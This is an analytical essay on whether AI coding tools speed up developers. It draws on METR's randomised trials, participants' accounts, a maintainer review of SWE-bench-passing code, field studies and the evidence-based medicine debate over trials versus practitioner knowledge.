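The blogger TFD (2026) looked for the same pattern in the later data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI sped up tasks by about 12% where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. Both figures are very uncertain. TFD gives no confidence intervals, and chose the one-hour cut-off after experimenting, because higher cut-offs tended to produce bigger differences. METR's interval for the newly recruited developers runs from 15% faster to 9% slower, so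 a seven-point difference between two parts of the data could easily be chance. The cut-off also favours long tasks, since a task predicted to drop from ten hours to nine meets it but one predicted to drop from fifty minutes to five does not.

The two datasets together modestly support the idea that developers rank tasks better than they measure effects, though this may not hold for people in general. In the companion experiment by Yu and colleagues, people expected AI to save more than two minutes on a logic problem, one of the larger savings they predicted. With AI, the problem took them nearly two minutes longer, partly because the chatbot's answers were long and hard to follow. They expected AI to be faster on 18 of the 24 tasks, but it was reliably faster on only three. Developers have much more practice at their own work than these participants had at logic problems, which may be why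 they did better.

The late-2025 data also lack many of the tasks that would best test the ranking. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

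## What did the participants see that the average hides?

The 19% slowdown in METR's 2025 trial is an average over 16 developers. Three of them, Domenic Denicola, Ruben Bloom and Quentin Anthony, have publicly described how their own tasks went, and they explain the slowdown differently. Anthony had the best result in the trial.

### Three accounts from inside the trial

Denicola maintains jsdom, a project written in JavaScript that reproduces much of a web browser, mostly so that people can test websites automatically. He has run it since 2012 and is now its only active maintainer. On weekends in March and April 2025 he worked through 19 tasks, nine with AI and ten without, and wrote a report on each.

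He mostly used Cursor's agent mode, in which the AI searches and edits files by itself, and was surprised by how badly its code fitted the project. The agent did not follow conventions it could have copied from neighbouring files, such as linking each test to the bug it covers. It was also poor at turning web standards into code, because the models tended to work from outdated versions in their training data. On repetitive tests, a carefully refined prompt would produce three or four good ones in a row before the output went wrong and he had to start a new session.

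Denicola enjoyed these tasks more than he would have without AI, because getting the agent to do everything was a kind of game. But when he reread his reports and saw how much time the missteps had taken, the slowdown no longer surprised him. Rereading them corrected the impression he had from memory, although he already knew the trial's result by then.

He also wondered whether METR had just been unlucky. Two of his AI tasks each took more than four hours, when he had estimated 30 minutes for one and an hour for the other. But he had also overestimated some tasks and underestimated others when working without AI, and he decided to trust the statistics over his own guesses about particular tasks.

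Denicola had hardly used coding agents before, because his employer, Google, bars its staff from using most outside AI tools at work. But he doubts that inexperience explains much, since agent mode was easy to learn. He thinks some of the causes METR identified matter more: large existing projects, developers who are already experts in them, and unreliable AI output. For future work, he thinks running several agents in parallel is more promising than supervising one. He would write detailed instructions and run all nine AI tasks at once, so that if one agent got stuck for half an hour, he could review another's code. The trial was not set up to measure that way of working.

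Bloom, who works on the software behind an online discussion forum, describes losing time more through his own habits when using the AI than through the AI itself. While a prompt was running, he would look at social media, and he often stayed there long after the answer was ready. He also kept fixing the same small breaches of the project's conventions, which he could have prevented by writing standing instructions for the model.

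Bloom says he was more conscientious during the trial, and Denicola says the screen recording kept him from getting distracted. If other developers reacted the same way, the trial missed some of the time people lose to AI in ordinary use, so on this point the participants' accounts are less favorable to the tools than the trial's result.

Bloom's other observation favours the tools. He held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and he left out large, open-ended new work because it was hard to define in advance. Many developers in METR's follow-up experiment also reported withholding tasks. This does not bias the comparison between submitted tasks, but it means the result may not apply to the rest of the developers' work. Suppose a developer's week contains ten hours of ordinary tasks, which AI lengthens by 19%, and five hours of tasks he would withhold,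 which AI halves. He loses nearly two hours on the first group and saves two and a half on the second. He is right that AI saves him time overall, even though a trial of only the ordinary tasks would correctly show a slowdown.

METR's interval for Bloom alone ran from a 40% speedup to a 200% slowdown, so the trial provides very little evidence about whether AI slowed him.

Anthony took 38% less time when AI was allowed. He trains AI models for a living, and his tasks in the trial were on GPT-NeoX, a library for training large language models. In Engineering Enablement's *Unpacking METR's findings*, a podcast interview, he says that he did not use Cursor. He preferred a plain chat window that let him switch between models, because he could not see what Cursor was sending to them.

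He credits his result to habits he developed after noticing, some years earlier, that models were slowing him down. He gives a model 10 or 15 minutes and then writes the code himself. He treats struggling more with the model than with the problem as a sign to stop. He starts a new chat when a long one starts producing errors, and he blocks social media and does small chores while he waits. He thinks other developers lost time because they kept prompting a model after it had failed, got distracted while waiting, or gave models work they were bad at, such as low-level code for graphics chips.

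Anthony still defended the trial's data as real. The average slowdown shocked him, but he looked at some of the other participants' public code and judged them to be good developers. He also admits that he had never timed himself before METR did. Throughout the trial he told METR that AI was speeding him up. Most of the other developers believed the same, and most of them were wrong, so no one could have identified him as the exception from his confidence alone.

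### How impressive is the best result of sixteen?

Chance could explain some of Anthony's lead. Even if AI slowed all 16 developers by exactly 19% and nobody had any special skill, their individual results would vary because each is based on about 15 tasks, and someone would still come first.

The size of that variation follows from figures in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The confidence interval for the whole trial implies a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.079 in log time, based on 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. Dividing 0.079 by √(1/136 + 1/110) gives a spread of about 0.62 per task. For a developer with eight tasks in one condition and seven in the other, the standard error is then

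*0.62 × √(1/8 + 1/7) ≈ 0.3*

The lowest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard errors below the mean. A 19% slowdown is 0.174 in log time, so the expected best result is

*0.174 − 1.77 × 0.3 ≈ −0.36, and e^−0.36 ≈ 0.70*

The luckiest developer would appear to take 30% less time with AI, even though AI had actually slowed that person by 19%. In about one in five such trials, the best result would be at least 38% less time. Anthony's figure is also noisier than most, because he completed only five tasks in each condition. His standard error is about 0.4, so his 95% interval runs from roughly 70% less time to 35% more.

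Under the same assumption, about 72% of developers would appear slower with AI, and METR found 75%. The share who appeared faster is therefore about what chance would produce if AI had sped up nobody.

The calculation assumes that Anthony had no advantage, so it can't show that he was merely lucky. It does show that a result like his was fairly likely even if his methods don't work, which makes the 38% weak evidence for them. If his gain was real, it could have come from his project instead. GPT-NeoX was four years old and had about 100,000 lines of code, which made it much younger and smaller than the average project in the trial. METR thinks that project size contributed to the slowdown.

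His account of how he worked doesn't depend on the 38%. He knows how long he let a model try before giving up, and stopping after ten minutes may be good advice. But when he explains why other people failed, he is making a causal claim about work he mostly did not watch. Researchers could test that claim by randomly assigning some developers a time limit on each attempt with AI.

### Objections from outside the trial

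Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, objected that only one of the 16 developers had used Cursor for more than a week. He argued that the trial showed that people are slower while they learn a new tool, and almost nothing about skilled users. This objection concerns external validity. He also disputed METR's description of the developers as having moderate AI experience, which concerns construct validity. David Rein, one of the paper's authors, replied that seven of them had used language models for more than 100 hours and another seven for between 10 and 100. Shear gave those hours little weight because he considers working in Cursor a different skill from prompting a chatbot.

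The software engineer Simon Willison made a similar argument in a post about *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. He suggested that AI-assisted programming has a steep learning curve, and that the developers had slowed down while climbing it. Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, gave him several replies:

- Some earlier studies found speedups among developers with no more experience of their tools, so inexperience doesn't explain why this trial came out differently.
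- The expert forecasters knew how much experience the developers had and still predicted large gains.
- Developers with a great deal of AI experience might have become worse at working without it. A trial would then find a larger speedup even if AI helped them no more than before.

The second reply is stronger than it sounds, because the expert forecasters expected tasks to take almost 40% less time even though METR had told them that only a quarter of the developers had used Cursor. The true share was 44%. If inexperience caused the slowdown, the forecasters badly underestimated how hard Cursor is to learn.

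The slowdown probably wasn't due to developers lacking a skill that takes only days to learn, because it stayed about the same when METR left out each developer's first few AI tasks, up to the first eight. But the data can't rule out that they lacked a skill that takes hundreds of hours to learn, as Rush acknowledged. The participants' experiences don't settle the question either. Denicola was a beginner with agents but doubts that this mattered, while Anthony had used language models heavily since about 2022 and had the best result.

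Some reports overstated the evidence that experience with Cursor helps. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* credited a 38% gain to the one developer thought to have used Cursor for more than 50 hours. METR put that developer's gain at about 25%. The 38% matches the result for Anthony, who avoided Cursor, so the article seems to have combined two people.

Other critics pointed to the choice of projects and developers. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called well-understood open-source projects close to a worst case for AI tools, because the code must meet local requirements and the developer knows much that the AI does not. Newman added that the developers were used to their projects' strict style rules and worked very efficiently, which set a high standard for AI to beat. In earlier METR research, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers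 to fix the same kind of issue.

These objections concern external validity, and METR largely accepts them. The data support the point about expertise, since AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best. The trial offers less evidence about project size, because it included no small new projects for comparison. Newman cites a 2024 study in which developers with access to AI completed 26% more tasks, with larger gains for the less experienced. That fits the objection, but those developers defined their tasks after they knew whether they would have AI, so they may have divided their work into tasks differently.

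How much this limits the trial depends on the question being asked. METR wanted to know whether AI could speed up AI research. Experienced people do much of that research on code they know well, so studying experts is an advantage here. But Newman points out that people in AI labs also do work that suits AI better, such as writing code for a small training experiment.

The objection that the tools were weak is also about external validity. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025. Cursor had made agent mode its default only that February, and Claude Code was still in preview. METR lists outdated models among the unlikely causes of the slowdown because the developers used the best models available at the time, but it agreed that later models might speed up the same people. By July, Bloom thought the models had improved so much that he found it much harder to believe they were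 still slowing him down. The trial could not test whether newer models would speed developers up, but later evidence bears on this.

Mowshowitz also questioned the study's internal validity. METR paid by the hour, so developers had little reason to hurry and might have relaxed while the AI ran. Hourly pay applied in both conditions, so it could explain the slowdown only if it made people dawdle more with AI. That is possible, because waiting for a model gives people an excuse to stop working, and the screen recordings show somewhat more idle time with AI. METR expected the pay to have only a small effect. Bloom says the hourly pay gave him no reason to work slowly, since the money went to his employer and he had plenty of other work.

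### Maintainers against a benchmark

In 2026, METR used practitioners' judgement to check SWE-bench Verified, a controlled measure of AI itself. The benchmark contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An AI system receives an issue and the project's code and has to write a fix that passes a set of automated tests. Denicola's experience and METR's small test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had both suggested that code can work and still be unfit for a project, but neither could show how common that is.

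For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models and 47 that people had written for the same issues and the projects had accepted. METR did not tell them which were which. The maintainers worked on the code-hosting site GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave the main reason. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly.

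The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had accepted all of them at the time. METR therefore scored the AI models relative to that figure. Suppose a model's changes pass the tests on 60 issues out of 100, and the maintainers would accept 24 of them. Its adjusted score is 24 ÷ 0.68, or about 35%, compared with 60% from the tests. The real gap was similar, with test scores averaging 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' adjusted scores (standard error 2.7). Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

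Some of the rejections were about style or wordiness, as Denicola's experience would suggest. In other cases, the maintainers judged that the change broke other code or did not fix the issue, although it had passed the tests. In early 2025 the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the benchmark's issues, which was one reason the slowdown in METR's trial surprised people. METR says the slowdown is slightly less surprising given that maintainers reject some changes that pass the tests.

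These judgements are much stronger evidence than a maintainer's general remark that AI code is not good enough. Maintainers routinely decide whether to accept a particular change, and they can do so without imagining how long something would have taken without AI. METR chose the changes, so the maintainers could not report only the memorable failures. They didn't know who or what had written the code, which made it harder for a dislike of AI to affect the result. Their decisions on human-written changes also showed how strict they were in general. Without that comparison, the gap would have been 35 points, partly because of the maintainers' strictness rather than the quality of the AI's work.

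The review still has weaknesses. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects, or guessed from the style which code came from AI, and either could have made the AI look worse. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the AI look better. The 68% also has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's intervals do not include this. If the true figure were 55%, the model in the example would score 44%, still well below 60%.

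METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise the work after comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests, including tests that reject correct solutions. METR had assumed that any change that failed the tests was bad. When its maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 issues, they found a valid change for only one of the issues. The two figures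 measure different things, because OpenAI looked for faulty tests among the problems that models found hardest, while METR's maintainers judged particular changes.

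## Did later evidence bear the practitioners out?

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 to find out how newer tools had changed AI's effect on developers' speed. It published the results in February 2026 and warned that they were an unreliable measure of that effect. The results suggest a speedup, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, mainly because of what developers told it about the work they had kept out of the experiment.

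### The second experiment

METR (2026) reports that ten of the original 16 developers returned and 47 new ones joined them. They had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. The basic design stayed the same, but many developers now used coding agents such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

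The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

Some people nevertheless shared the result as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026) set out to correct this misreading in *METR's developer productivity research*. The 18% comes from only ten people. It is also a reduction in time per task, which is equivalent to completing about 22% more tasks in an hour.

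The change since the first trial has better support than the speedup itself. In log time, the first trial's estimate was 0.174 with a standard error of 0.079. The returning developers' estimate was −0.198, and their interval implies a standard error of about 0.144. The difference is 0.37, with a standard error of

*√(0.079² + 0.144²) ≈ 0.16*

If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. The calculation treats the two trials as independent, although they share ten people. It also can't separate better tools from other changes, such as the absence of six of the original developers or a different mix of tasks.

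### What the developers held back

A growing share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. One who had taken part in the first trial was "torn" about joining the second because they wanted to help but also liked using AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. For the same reason, 30% to 50% of developers had withheld some tasks.

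Tasks that nobody submits leave no trace in the data, so METR could hardly have found this out without asking. The answers also suggested which way the results were wrong. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on most tasks and 60% on the other 40%, and developers withhold all of the second group. The trial would correctly find a 10% saving on the tasks it received. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the average saving across them is

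*0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%*

The size of the error depends on how much work developers withhold from the trial and how much AI helps with that work. The trial would measure 10% in every case below.

| Real saving on withheld tasks | Average saving if developers withhold 10% of tasks | Average saving if developers withhold 40% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| None | 9% | 6% |

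METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, and the share of tasks withheld could be much smaller. METR believes the problem affected a minority of both developers and tasks, which limits the error, though the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI.

The saving on withheld tasks is also unknown. Developers may have expected 60%, but they got estimates of this kind wrong in the first trial. Even if the 60% is wrong, the later trial is too pessimistic if they were right that AI helps more with the withheld tasks than with the rest. They seem to be better at ranking tasks this way than at measuring effects, so METR's view of the direction of the bias is reasonable. The bottom row of the table shows the result if they ranked the tasks wrongly.

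Developers' refusals to work without AI are harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay by two thirds, which it thinks contributed to the refusals, though it attributes most of them to higher expectations of AI. The developers' remarks are also partly about comfort, and AI can make work easier without making it faster.

Some developers also abandoned tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks in that group. Unlike withholding tasks before the coin flip, this biases the comparison between the two groups. Suppose a developer has ten tasks in each condition and forecasts two hours for every one. Without AI, eight take two hours and two take ten, an average of 3.6 hours. AI halves these times, so the average falls to 1.8 hours. If the developer gives up on the two long tasks only when working without AI, the average without it appears to be 2 hours, and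 a real saving of 50% looks like 10%. METR's adjustment for forecast difficulty can't correct this, because the forecasts were all the same.

When developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, their recorded times could make AI look slower than it was if they counted all the time until the agent finished, or faster if they left out time spent thinking about the agent's work. Some also told METR that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they used AI. Comparing times doesn't measure these differences.

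METR considers the raw estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI sped these developers up, but only very weak evidence for how much the effect has grown. In its progress report for December 2025 to February 2026, METR made the stronger claim that recent models "cause material acceleration", but also called the trial method unreliable. The intervals alone don't support that claim, which also relies on the developers' accounts of what they left out.

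Bloom and others were therefore probably right that a trial of this kind misses the work where AI helps most. The second experiment gave much less support to claims of very large speedups, since nobody measured the tasks on which those speedups would have occurred.

### Trials by other researchers

Most trials before METR's had favoured AI. The 56% speedup came from an experiment in which developers wrote a small web server with GitHub Copilot, as *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) recounts. The 21% speedup came from Google's internal trial, and the 26% rise in completed tasks that Newman cites came from three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers accounted for most of that rise, and senior developers who knew their code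 well gained little or nothing measurable. METR's 2025 participants resembled those senior developers, so its results conflict with the earlier ones less than the averages suggest.

Other field experiments have had mixed results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reviews earlier work, including some experiments that found no significant change in the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project accepts) and one that found a significant rise. The results may differ partly because researchers measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* lists 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes across the literature, and a single study typically uses five.

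In December 2026, Anthropic published *Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, a large randomised trial of a coding agent among social scientists rather than professional programmers. Anthropic recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. Over six months, those given access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

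Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so a difference could still appear. Free access also increased AI use only a little. In the group that had it, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group, and the gaps for cleaning data and checking results were 9 and 11 percentage points. When so few people change what they do, even a large benefit to them can disappear in the average.

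Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had started using coding agents on their own. They produced more research than researchers who had not, and an automated grader rated their work more highly. But productive researchers may adopt new tools sooner, so this comparison alone is not enough reason to expect that the free subscriptions produced more papers.

Measuring speed alone can also miss effects on comprehension. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 52 developers in which AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among those who used it for explanations instead of delegating the work. This gives some support to Nate Rush's suggestion that heavy users of AI could become worse at working without it, although a comprehension test doesn't measure how fast someone can work unaided.

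### More code and more software

Researchers have much more data on agents from companies' records than from trials. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026, when the company was introducing Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that engineers run from a command line. Engineers who adopted either tool merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimate they would have otherwise, and the increase lasted throughout the four-month study. Because the engineers already had other versions of Copilot, this is the effect of adding a new kind of AI tool rather than the effect of having any AI.

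Engineers chose for themselves whether to use the tools, and those who did were not typical. Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had been creating none. The odds also more than tripled when over a quarter of an engineer's colleagues under the same senior manager were using it. The researchers compared adopters' output with an estimate of what they would have produced without the tools, which is better than comparing it with everyone else's. But an agent could still look more useful than it is if engineers picked it up at the start of a busy project.

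Merged code is also only a step towards software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub before and after they took up AI tools, using similar developers as controls. Commits, or saved changes to the code, rose by 40% with tools that complete code as people type. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. But MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reports that this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage.

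Their explanation is that people still have to do other parts of the work, and AI output is a poor substitute for that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. A standard formula in economics shows how strong such a bottleneck can be. Giving AI output and human effort equal weight, for illustration, it becomes

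*output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)*

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If both inputs start at 1 and AI output rises by 180% to 2.8, total output rises by only 24%. Unlimited AI output would raise total output by 26%. The exact figures depend on the assumption of equal weights, but the example is meant to show how quickly the gain levels off.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found one such bottleneck in records from 718 companies. AI agents made developers more productive at coding, but colleagues took longer to review the code, left more comments and sent a larger share of it back for revision. A developer who reports that an agent writes code several times as fast may therefore be right, even if the employer sees only a modest increase in finished software. Neither study used random assignment, but both fit the reports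 of developers in METR's first trial who spent much of their time checking and repairing what AI had written.

### Measuring the effect without taking AI away

METR proposed several ways around the problems in its second experiment. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more developers to work without AI. Giving every developer the same task would prevent them from withholding tasks, but the study would then cover work they had not chosen. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would remove the temptation to withhold particular tasks, but it would deter even more of the people who dislike working without AI and make effects harder to detect.

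The other proposals were to observe how developers use AI in their ordinary work, to ask better survey questions, and to keep testing what agents can do alone. METR's survey of 349 technical workers was one attempt at better questions. For a study of ordinary work, METR's Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026. She calculated a daily figure for each person:

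*time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI*

Deng measured the time spent by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was directing several agents, which avoids double counting parallel work. Deng estimated the time without AI by having one language model summarise long transcripts and another estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the same successful results. Deng told the second model to give no credit for failed attempts or time spent setting up agents.

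The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. Deng checked the language model's estimates against 34 human ones, and on average they were within a factor of two or three. But the human estimates were also guesses, because nobody had done the work unaided and timed it. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken without AI, and a fifth estimated eight other sessions from the resulting code and task descriptions. The check therefore shows that the model's estimates resemble those of METR's staff, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

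Deng treats the results as a soft upper bound on how much more productive AI made these people. One reason is that they used Claude Code for only part of their work. Someone who spends four hours coding four times as fast and another four in meetings that AI doesn't shorten does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, which makes them 2.5 times as productive over the whole day. Other reasons are that the model's time estimates were usually longer than the human estimators', and that some of the work was not worth doing without AI. The bound is soft because staff also used AI in other ways, such as through chat windows, and could in principle have gained more from those.

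This makes the method more useful for rejecting extreme claims than for confirming modest ones. A factor of 13 is hard to reconcile with a claim to be 100 times as productive, but an upper bound of 1.5 is compatible with a real gain of 20%, no gain or a loss. Deng believes the true effect was probably positive, but the transcripts can't establish that.

They do offer a clue about what METR's trials may have missed. The person with the highest factor ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between about 1.1 and 1.5. METR's first trial measured tasks one at a time, so it may have understated what AI can do for someone who runs several agents in parallel, as Denicola proposed. But the people who run many agents may be those with many small, low-value tasks.

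Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has applied the same approach to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced developer working without AI. On a small but growing fraction of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure. Counting only merged changes improves on session transcripts by excluding abandoned attempts, but the time without AI is still only a model estimate.

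Thomas Kwa takes another approach in a piece listed in METR's *Notes*, a collection of rough research updates. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have made individual researchers there more than twice as productive. Like the upper bound from transcripts, his method converts a large increase in output into a much smaller gain in productivity, but it relies on an economic model instead of a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI.

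By early December 2026, METR did not appear to have published a redesigned trial comparing work with and without AI. It had published a pilot of the fixed-task design that compared two AI models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

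This design avoids the main problems of the second experiment, because nobody has to give up AI or choose which tasks to submit, and time spent waiting for an agent doesn't count. It measures how much more one model helps than another, so a series of such trials could track progress across models. To convert the result into a gain over unaided work, researchers would still need to know how much Opus 4.6 helped compared with no AI.

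## Does a trial always outrank knowledge of how something works?

Doctors, statisticians and philosophers have argued since the 1990s over whether a controlled trial should override what practitioners know from experience or from understanding how a treatment works. Many of the objections programmers raised to METR's trial resemble ones made in that debate.

### Why doctors demoted experience

In 1992 a group of doctors, many at McMaster University in Canada, announced a new approach to medicine. *Evidence-Based Medicine* (Guyatt, Cairns and colleagues, 1992) illustrates it with a junior doctor whose patient has just had his first seizure and wants to know how likely another is. Under the old approach, she asks a senior colleague, who says the risk is high but can't put a number on it. Under the new one, she spends half an hour and $2.68 on a library search. She can then tell the patient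 that his risk of another seizure within a year is between 43% and 51%, and that it will probably fall below 20% if he goes 18 months without one.

The study she finds followed patients after a first seizure and counted how many had another, so it was not a trial. The founders mainly objected to medical authority that rested on experience nobody had recorded systematically.

Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, give two reasons to distrust a doctor's experience with a treatment. Patients often recover anyway, so a doctor may credit a treatment that did nothing. A single doctor also sees too few patients to notice a modest effect. Suppose a new drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60%, and a doctor gives it to 20 patients and the old drug to 20 others. There is nearly a one in three chance that no more patients will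 recover on the new drug than on the old one.

The founders gave less weight to mechanistic reasoning because treatments that ought to work in theory can fail in practice, but they still valued it, along with experience. They thought that doctors learn to take a history and examine a patient from experienced colleagues, not from formal studies, and that many parts of practice would never be properly tested. They also wanted doctors to use their understanding of disease to judge whether a trial's result applied to a patient who was too old or too ill to have taken part. They warned teachers not to suggest that a study without randomisation is useless.

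No trial had tested their approach, and they did not expect anyone to run a long-term one. They recommended the approach partly because the reasoning behind it seemed compelling, though they admitted that compelling reasoning had often misled doctors.

### What random assignment guarantees

The philosopher John Worrall objected in 2002 to the claim that random assignment balances the groups on every factor, known and unknown. Researchers randomise a trial only once, and chance can put more of the sicker patients in one group. The number of factors that might matter is also unlimited. If each of 100 independent factors has a 5% chance of ending up badly unbalanced, the chance that at least one does is *1 − 0.95^100*, or 99.4%. Worrall thought randomisation had the more modest benefit of stopping doctors from steering the patients they expect to do well towards one treatment.

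In *Randomization, ratios and rationality* (2012), the statistician Stephen Senn replies that the factors matter only through their combined effect on the outcome. Anything that might differ between the groups also varies within them, where researchers can see its effect. Imagine 100 unknown factors, each equally likely to lengthen or shorten a patient's recovery by an hour. Together they give recovery times a standard deviation of √100 = 10 hours, which shows up in the data even if nobody can name a single factor. With 100 patients in each group, the margin of error is

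*1.96 × 10 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 2.8 hours*

With 400 such factors, both the spread and the margin would double. The confidence interval therefore already allows for unknown factors. The groups in a trial don't have to be balanced on everything, though Worrall is right that they almost never are.

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright accept Senn's point but think people still trust single trials too much. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), they distinguish an unbiased estimate from a precise one. An unbiased method is right on average over many imaginary repetitions. If a treatment saves 10 minutes, a method that gives 30 minutes half the time and −10 the other half is unbiased, but every estimate is off by 20 minutes.

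In METR's first trial, random assignment happened to put harder tasks in the AI group. METR could correct for this only because developers who knew the code had forecast how long each task would take, so their knowledge made the trial more precise.

Senn's reassurance is weaker when a few people respond very strongly, because the result depends on which group they are assigned to. Deaton and Cartwright simulated a treatment with no average effect in the population but very large benefits for a few people. Standard tests should wrongly detect an effect about 5% of the time, but they did so in 14% of trials with 25 people in each group and 6% of trials with 500 in each group.

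Researchers can reduce the influence of extreme values by taking logarithms, as METR did, but Deaton and Cartwright point out that the study then answers a different question. METR's 19% is the average proportional change per task. An employer who pays by the hour cares about total hours, which a few very long tasks can dominate.

Deaton and Cartwright also argue that pure randomisation wastes what researchers already know. William Gosset, a statistician at the Guinness brewery, showed that deliberately arranged field trials could give more precise answers than random ones. Ronald Fisher's case for randomisation won anyway, because randomisation gives a sound basis for calculating how far chance could explain a result. Deaton and Cartwright acknowledge that it also helps to persuade people who don't share the researchers' assumptions, as when a company wants to convince sceptics of its product.

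### Why a result there may not hold here

Cartwright has long argued that a trial shows only that a treatment worked for the people in it, in the place where it was run. Concluding that it will work somewhere else requires at least two premises that the trial doesn't establish: that the treatment can work in the same way there, and that whatever else it needs is present.

Deaton and Cartwright call these other requirements support factors. A television left on can burn down a house, but only with support factors such as faulty wiring and flammable material. Because an average effect depends on how many people have the support factors, it can differ from place to place even if the treatment works the same way in each.

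Suppose a government pays parents to have their children vaccinated. The payments raise vaccination by 50 percentage points among families who live near a clinic and have no effect on the rest. A perfect trial would find an average gain of 40 points in a region where 80% of families live near a clinic, but only 10 points in a region where 20% do.

Real programmes vary at least as much. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of how payments with conditions like these affected school attendance in different countries. The estimates ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38, and all but four were positive. The size of the effect didn't carry over between countries, but its direction usually did, because the support factors it needs are common: most parents want money and don't object to school, and most places have schools.

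Repeating a trial doesn't remove the problem. Deaton and Cartwright borrow Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that learns from long experience to expect food when the farmer comes each morning. On Christmas morning, he wrings its neck. To foresee this, the chicken needed to know why the farmer was feeding it. A randomised trial of his visits would also have led it to expect food.

Practitioners often know whether the support factors are present in their own setting, such as whether the local clinic is open or whether a programmer's project has conventions that an AI model has no access to. This contribution is easy to overlook in a hierarchy of study types. However, it can only show that the result might differ in their setting. To estimate by how much, practitioners would also need to know how strongly each factor matters.

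### Evidence of a correlation and of a mechanism

In 2007, Federica Russo and Jon Williamson made the stronger claim that to establish that one thing causes another, scientists need evidence of both a correlation between the two and a mechanism connecting them. A correlation can arise from chance, bias or a hidden common cause. A real mechanism may be too weak to matter, or another mechanism may cancel it out.

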